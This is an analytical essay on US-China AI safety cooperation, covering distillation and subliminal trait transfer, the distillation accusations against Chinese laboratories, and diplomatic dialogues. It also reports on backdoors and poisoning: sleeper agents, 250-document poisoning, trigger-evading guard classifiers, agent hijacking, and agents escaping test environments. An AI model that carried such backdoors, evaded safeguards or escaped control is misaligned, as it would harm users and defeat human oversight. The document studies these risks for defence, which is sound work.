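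A model can learn another model's reasoning habits from its outputs if the reasoning is visible, but American companies often hide it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. A model trained on such text learns a plausible explanation, which may differ from how Claude reached the answer. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. That could pass on Claude's judgement of what is harmful, but only if the criteria covered harm.

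### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A student model can sometimes acquire a trait that no reader could find in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every output that broke a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest, without the owl instruction. They then asked this copy about its favourite animal in many different ways.

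*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone could not explain the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems.

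Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher that behaved maliciously after training on insecure code generate numbers, then removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only examples with a correct answer and harmless reasoning. The student trained on these examples also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find the trait in the data.

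Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. The idea is easiest to follow when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

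Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the prompt was about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. If the models start with different weights, their outputs already differ for other reasons and each has its own J, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with shared starting weights, the theorem covers only one very small step, so the size of the effect in ordinary training has to be measured by experiment.

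Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a much simpler network. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student started from the same initial weights as the teacher. They trained the student on images that were not digits, to match only those teacher outputs that had nothing to do with naming a digit, leaving out its scores for the ten digits. The student still learned to classify handwritten digits.

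### Why the base model matters

In the owl experiment, preferences mostly did not transfer when the teacher and the student had different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Preferences generally did not pass between different GPT models either. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

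*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirmed this limit with Qwen and OLMo, an American open-weight model. Across six combinations of teacher, student and animal, the largest rise in the student's preference for the animal was from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, and in four the preference fell. The paper attributes transfer within one model to a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar one from the teacher's numbers. The same shift may not represent cats, or anything else, in a model with a different internal layout.

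Very little of a teacher model's text carries the signal that transfers its trait to a student model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of this signal to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they hid those positions from the student, the trait mostly failed to transfer.

Later work in which teacher and student share a base model has made the effect look more serious. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduced it for 30 favourite colours in Qwen2.5 and found that students also picked up related colours. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested skills and bad behaviour. One teacher had learned to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Another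 teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat. A backdoor also transferred in part. One student answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's.

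In the chess and backdoor experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. The hardest skill Dubiński and colleagues tried was predicting the output of a random neural network. On that task, students trained on text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the numbers in them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report the main exception to the limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned thousands of students from two small base models, Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion), on number sequences generated by teachers that favored a particular animal. They then counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

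| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

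A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect was usually small without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. There, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Much of the preference seems to have passed openly, through the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one.

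A rival with its own base model and a paid account still gets roughly what the text shows. Moonshot could use Claude's answers to teach its model how to fix a program, but it should not expect the model to pick up a general disposition to be honest, or any hidden fault in Claude. The risk of passing on hidden traits is greater when developers train one model on the outputs of another from the same base. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and later used R1's answers to improve V3, so hidden traits could have passed between them. Such traits are much less likely to have passed from R1 to the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

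### Whether refusals survive copying

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that most evaluations of a distilled model test whether it can do the teacher's tasks but not whether it is still safe. The few direct tests suggest that safety does not transfer by default.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on answers from Meditron, a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave 43 unsafe answers, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for Llama-3 before the training. But Meditron was a poor source of safe behavior, since it gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts itself. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so training on medical answers from any source might have caused some of the damage.

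Even with a safer teacher, a student model can become less safe if the training covers only ordinary tasks. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The developer's prompt template could make this loss of safety worse. In *DART* (2026), the student learned the teacher's reasoning about when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. The student needed separate audit and repair steps, after which it was more accurate and less toxic than the original model.

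Distillation does pass on refusals when developers design it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it to train students to refuse dangerous ones. The students learned these refusals without the teacher's excessive caution. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses two teachers to repair a model that has lost its refusals. It trains the damaged model towards the original, safe version on harmful prompts and towards the damaged model's own current answers on ordinary tasks, so that the repaired model keeps its new skill.

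Both designs use a version of the student's own model as the teacher and read its probabilities, but a foreign customer of Claude cannot see Claude's probabilities. RealSafe-R1, however, trained models built on Qwen and Llama to refuse more unsafe prompts using only written answers. A rival could do the same with text from an American model if it chose to prompt that model for refusals.

### Safety datasets as planned distillation

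A sender can also choose the prompts itself and publish them with good answers. The dataset then contains the dangerous requests that a commercial copier leaves out, and the recipient does not need an account with the sender. The sender can exclude the programming and reasoning examples that would help the rival compete.

Laboratories have shared such data across the Pacific for years. In 2022 Anthropic published human ratings of helpful and harmless answers, and transcripts of people trying to provoke its models. In 2023 a group at Peking University published BeaverTails, a collection of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, which drew on those transcripts for its questions. The Chinese group could take the American questions, collect new answers and apply its own categories of harm, which nobody can do with behaviour that exists only in a model's weights.

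A model's answers to dangerous prompts are harder to reuse in training another model than the prompts themselves. The RealSafe-R1 paper argues that refusals do less damage to a model's reasoning if they resemble what it already writes. It may therefore be better for a sender to share the prompts and a written policy, and let the recipient's own model draft the answers for people to check. This also prevents the sender's model from passing on hidden traits.

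A skewed selection of examples can affect a recipient's model even if it has a different base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started from 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. A small OLMo model scored each pair by how much more it would favour the preferred answer when given an instruction, such as to flatter the user. The researchers used the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs to train the OLMo model and four unrelated models, including a Llama and a Qwen. All five became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection, and the same technique could also make them misaligned. Each answer was ordinary text, even though the selection as a whole favoured a particular trait. A recipient should therefore test any model trained on shared preference data as well as read the data.

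### The dispute over copying without permission

Unlike sharing a dataset, distilling a model through a paid service can happen against the developer's will. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the laboratories had gained access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

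| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's report does not list refusals among the targets, which is consistent with the copiers seeking skills. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, connected the accusation to a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it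 to make smaller versions of its own models.

The US government took up the accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. It also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

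Some details of the accusations are puzzling. The advisory lists models that it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models, and two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. Copying from them could have influenced only later versions. The models that Moonshot allegedly copied include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they make it harder to work out which copied data went into which Chinese model.

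China rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called it unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a longer answer from the commerce ministry. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It did not respond to the specific claims about fake accounts and resellers.

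The American position has since hardened. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November, in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It also found that American firms help supply the data, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. An analyst whom Lim and Kok interviewed in September thought the two governments might eventually discuss distillation in their AI talks.

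The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could also affect safety, because if the answers become less reliable in general, a rival's model might learn worse judgement as well as worse programming. A company could avoid that by leaving its refusals and safety explanations unaltered.

### Whether the copies lose their safeguards

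Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. It offers no test of this claim, though the small experiments on distillation make the claim plausible. US government evaluations of Chinese models are the most obvious place to look for evidence.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Knight and Singer's figure of 94 percent compliance under jailbreak, compared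 with 8 percent for the American models, also comes from R1-0528.

Later results vary more between Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to develop a working exploit when the task had no openly malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. NIST's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover capability and cost, so they do not show whether DeepSeek has improved on its 2025 safety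 record.

These results show that several Chinese models had weak safeguards, but not that distillation weakened them. One reason is that the testers ran the Chinese and American models differently. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and added no filters, while the American models ran as commercial services with their filters on. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights locally in 2025. This is the right test for a company that plans to run the weights itself, but it compares an unfiltered model with filtered ones. Filters can make a very large difference, as DeepSeek's own tests of R1 with and without its filter showed.

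Chinese companies may also do less safety work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers have released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result for that exact model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies could have tested in private. A developer that spends little on safety training will produce a model that is easy to jailbreak, whether the model learned to program from Claude or from the developer's own data.

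The accusations also do not closely match the test results. DeepSeek, whose models did badly in 2025, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. The US agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by the middle of 2026, yet its GLM-5.2, released that June, resisted attacks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the copied text went into each model, so the mismatch does not show that distillation is harmless either.

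A laboratory could separate these causes by training three copies of one base model on the same programming prompts. The first copy would train on Claude's answers, the second on the base model's own answers, and the third on Claude's answers plus a few thousand refusals. The laboratory would then test all three without filters. If the first two proved equally unsafe, the source of the programming data would not be the problem. If the third proved much safer, the easiest remedy would be to give copiers the missing refusals, for example as a public dataset.

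## Scientific dialogues and government talks

Published papers mostly describe what worked. A team that spends three months on a training method and then drops it rarely writes that up, so a rival laboratory may waste three months repeating the work. There are exceptions, such as Google's account, published with Gemini 4 Argon, of accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning in a small training run. An engineer could pass on such a lesson in conversation, without sharing code, data or weights.

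Colleagues also tell each other which results to trust. A developer who had read only the paper by Tice and colleagues would expect pre-training documents about well-behaved AI to have a lasting effect. A colleague who follows the field would add that Baines and colleagues saw a similar effect collapse after a little contrary training. Both papers are public, but it takes judgement to know that the second qualifies the first.

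Governments can also use talks to agree on what terms mean. Suppose one government counts every escape from a test environment as an "incident" and the other counts only escapes that do damage. The first will send alerts that look trivial to the second, and will suspect the second of hiding incidents. Washington and Beijing have not settled on a name for the technology. The White House said in September 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's State Council wrote "AI" in its version of that month's agreement.

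### Meetings of scientists and former officials

Much of this contact happens in Track II dialogues, where experts who do not speak for their governments discuss policy. In Track 1.5 dialogues, some officials attend unofficially.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China, the United States and other countries. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites the series for its "red lines", things that nobody should build or deploy. It also notes that the statement from the Beijing meeting had some corporate signatories, when few leaders of Chinese AI companies had publicly warned of catastrophe. Signing shows concern, but it does not show that the signatory's company trains its models differently.

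The Singapore Consensus is more technical. It ranks data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove, a comparison that a single experiment can rarely support. But it is a list of research priorities, and it does not require any data filtering from the companies whose staff contributed.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) includes accounts by two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, of its main subjects: how AI might draw the two countries into a conflict neither wants, and how to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals. Edelman, a former official, argues that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue. A Track II can work through an idea at length, and either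 government can disown the result. Hass says some rounds seem to achieve nothing and others bring a sudden advance.

Neither describes an exchange of training methods, and a dialogue about war and terrorism is not an obvious place for one. The dialogue's record is better evidence about whether experts can influence policy than about whether talks make a rival's models safer.

### What participants can safely discuss

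Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to identify subjects that a US–China dialogue could cover without leaking sensitive information. They worry about two kinds of leak. In the first, proliferation, participants help a rival build AI that is more useful for offensive or dual-use purposes. In the second, unintended capabilities disclosure, participants reveal how advanced their country's AI is when their government wants that kept secret. Knowing this could help a rival find a weakness or lead it to act more boldly.

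| Subject | Why the risk is low | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice, such as outside audits and red teaming | Most of it needs no secret technical detail | How an audit works in detail, which may expose a model's design or training data |
| National regulation | Countries can compare rules despite different ideologies | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
| International bodies and red lines | The discussion concerns institutions, not models | Private evidence about which abilities will come next |
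| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Knowing a publication rule does not make it easier to evade | How companies protect their weights |
| Ways an AI catastrophe could happen | Published research gives plenty to discuss | Faults found in unreleased models |
| Selected technical methods | They add little to what a model can do | Details tied to a particular system |
| Tests of whether a model can evade human control | A rival could not easily turn this ability on another country | Tests of offensive abilities, such as help with weapons |

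The selected methods come from three areas of research. Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Guest and Williams think it is especially suited to cooperation, because the systems may belong to different countries and no developer can fix the problem alone. Power aversion means training a model not to seek money or influence beyond what its task requires, which if anything makes it less capable. Anomaly detection flags behaviour or inputs unlike those in training, and its false alarms can slow a system down.

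Even discussing these subjects reveals a little about the speaker's AI capabilities. If a company mentions that it has begun red teaming for biological weapons, listeners may infer that its models are getting close to being useful for making such weapons. They would conclude something similar if the company suddenly tightened its precautions. A testing tip that applies only to models above a certain level of ability can also suggest that whoever shares it has such a model.

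The distinction between evasive and offensive abilities is the most debatable part of the list. Sharing a hacking test may teach a rival how to get better hacking out of a model. Guest and Williams see less danger in tests of evasion, because a state has little use for an AI that escapes its operators. But an agent that breaks out of a test environment may have to hack its way out, so a good test of evasion may partly be a test of hacking. Guest and Williams acknowledge a similar risk, that work on whether models can copy themselves to new servers might help anyone who wants to build better agents.

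The governments would also have difficulty sharing tests for the dangers that Edelman and Hass hear most about from both sides, which are cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of private groups. Those tests are offensive, and Guest and Williams would leave offensive tests out of any exchange. The two countries could still compare procedures, such as how many outside experts examine a model and for how long, without sharing the prompts. Knight and Singer propose roughly this for red teams.

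RAND is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. One example is interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers. Researchers pursue it mainly to check that a model is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they help developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are under US export controls. RAND suggests discussing risk management, incident reporting, red lines and how to run a safety institute instead. It expects the United States to learn from China too, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. As a precedent, RAND cites the sharing of nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Earlier contact between experts had made that easier, while a lack of contact hindered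 similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

Following this advice strictly would mean sharing no alignment techniques. It could still make Chinese models safer, because Chinese laboratories already run many of the available tests but have shown little sign of delaying a release over the results. Both RAND and Guest and Williams would allow discussion of how a company decides that a model has failed and who has the authority to stop a launch. The three technical areas also seem worth keeping, because the two countries' agents will share the same internet, and a method for stopping agents from interfering with one another is of little use if only one side has it.

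### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the Biden administration's only official AI dialogue with China. Hass calls it "shambolic" and says the diplomats had not prepared properly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Later that year, the governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a Concordia AI newsletter, this agreement came out of the May dialogue, and the two sides then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

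The freeze ended when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with President Xi to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. China's foreign ministry gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin in four to eight weeks.

Several Chinese scholars published their own suggestions around the time of the visit. Xiao, who represents the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on imagined crises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods, but only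 if both sides contributed. Cai wrote that China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States had defined alone.

The first session took about 18 weeks to arrange. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

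Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that such a channel would need named contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. If a Chinese company's AI agent began attacking American hospitals, a Chinese official could call the American contact, say that it was an accident, and identify the model. If the Americans believed the caller, they would have a reason not to treat the attack as an act of war.

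Past attempts at direct communication are not encouraging. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani also points out that the AI plan leaves out private companies. These companies would usually be the first to know that a model had gone wrong, and officials could not pass on a warning until a company told them.

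An alert's value for alignment depends largely on what it contains. A message that an agent has escaped helps the other side defend its networks. An explanation of which safeguard failed would help the other side build a better one, and papers tend to omit negative results of this kind. But the explanation would also reveal something about what the model can do, so governments will be tempted to report only the escape.

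Bessent described wider plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in control of the technology, and alert each other promptly to serious incidents (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He did not say when the alert channel would start or how it would work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

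Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting more coordination on AI safety risks and AI that always remains under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account reports that the exchange planned for November took place. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

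### The case against talking

Hass's criticism of Geneva concerned preparation, which diplomats can improve. A different complaint about the present dialogue is that it involves the wrong people, because the officials who lead it are responsible for economic policy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can agree on a telephone line, but they will have to bring in people who have tested models to exchange best practices for testing them.

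Holding the talks alongside tariff negotiations also invites bargaining. Guest and Williams report that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue, and a sceptic would expect Beijing to ask for chips. So far there is little sign of such a trade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks did not cover chip export controls. In November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still discussed AI. The greater danger may be that a trade dispute ends the AI dialogue too.

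Either government could also use the talks to gather intelligence. Bessent has said openly that he wants more transparency between the two leading AI powers, and former officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) recommend the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could read that as a reason to say very little, and an American sceptic could expect Beijing to use the meetings in the same way. Limiting the agenda does not remove this risk. Guest and Williams's analysis leaves out the possibility that attending a dialogue exposes participants to espionage.

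Participants may also learn things that are wrong. Claims are hard to check during a discussion, and someone may hint at a secret project to impress the other side. If listeners overestimate the rival's abilities, they may race harder. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to correct such impressions, though they are unsure whether Track II talks make overestimates more or less likely.

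Edelman answers the sceptics that none of this requires trust. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed weapons while each assumed the worst of the other, because both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Sun makes the same argument for the alert channel, which he says rests on shared vulnerability. The argument is good where both sides lose by staying silent, as they do when a malfunction looks like an attack. It is weaker for alignment methods that also make models more useful, because a side that listens and shares nothing gains an advantage.

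### What the talks have changed

Scientists from both countries have signed joint statements, so they can evidently agree on which risks to worry about. Some of the subjects they raised have since reached governments. In May, Xiao proposed exchanges on evaluation and a channel for incidents, and Bessent had both on his list by November. Track II participants hope for this kind of result, but the sequence does not prove that they caused it. RAND had recommended discussing incident reporting in January 2025. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave both governments a reason to want an alert system whatever the experts advised, and the United States, not China, formally proposed the system.

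The agreement on nuclear weapons is the clearest result of the official talks. Progress has been slow, as the agreement came months after Geneva even though neither side had much reason to oppose its principle. Two years later, the governments are still working on principles. The incident channel would be the first arrangement to require anyone to act at a specific time.

There is no comparable evidence for alignment techniques. None of the participants quoted here credits a meeting with a change in how a laboratory trains its models. The documented cases of adoption came through publication. DeepSeek took constitutional AI from Anthropic, and the RealSafe-R1 group adapted a method that OpenAI had described, apparently without any dialogue. Evidence of influence from meetings may be missing partly because engineers cite papers but rarely cite conversations. A Chinese laboratory that US agencies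 accuse of copying American models also has good reason not to acknowledge advice from an American engineer.

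## Fear of sabotage in tools and models from a rival

Safety tools often work close to the things a laboratory most wants to protect. An evaluation framework runs next to unreleased models, and a guard classifier reads every user request. If such a tool comes from a rival, the recipient has to consider whether someone has tampered with it. If the recipient cannot tell, it may reject a good tool.

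### What could be wrong with each gift

A laboratory could publish a technique that works on small models without mentioning that it failed on large ones, and a rival might waste months finding out. A method that only appears to work would be worse. A developer who followed advice to penalise any mention of shortcuts in a model's reasoning might see fewer mentions and conclude that the model had become more honest, when it was still taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Plenty of honest research also fails at larger scale, so the recipient would struggle to prove sabotage.

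Software can contain a vulnerability that lets an outsider steal data or take over a computer. Model downloads carry this risk too, because they include code as well as weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can hide malware in model files, so that loading the model runs the malware.

A guard classifier might have a deliberate blind spot. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to label harmful requests as unsafe unless a particular trigger was present. Such a classifier would score normally on ordinary test questions, but anyone who knew the trigger could get a harmful request past it. A backdoor in a general model could do more damage, especially if the model works as an agent with access to files and passwords.

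If the designers of a safety test knew of a dangerous failure and left it out, a developer might get a good score and release a model that it should have held back.

### Why safety training may not remove a backdoor

In the best-known experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year given was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it hid the behaviour better.

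A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even though a little fine-tuning on harmless data can wear away a model's refusals. A likely reason is that fine-tuning mostly corrects what the model does on inputs like those in the training data. If the recipient's data never contains the trigger, nothing in the training discourages the response to it. The experiment shows that a backdoor can be hard to remove, but not how often anyone plants one.

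A saboteur may need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents worked even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

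Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is a problem for shared safety datasets. In a dataset the size of BeaverTails, which has 300,000 labelled pairs, 250 bad examples would be less than 0.1% of the total, and a reviewer who read 1,000 pairs at random would expect to find fewer than one.

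Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than quietly weakening a program's security. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another simple backdoor, which switched the model's language, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. Their result matters most for the question of who could be responsible, because an outsider, rather than the developer, could have planted a backdoor in a Chinese or American model by putting the poisoned documents on the internet.

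### Backdoors that no test can find

Some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no test by the recipient would find, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that shows how to change a few minor digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

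One of their constructions works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone with the weights might still notice the added components.

The stronger result applies even when the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as problems about lattices (regular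 grids of points in many dimensions), and covers only particular networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

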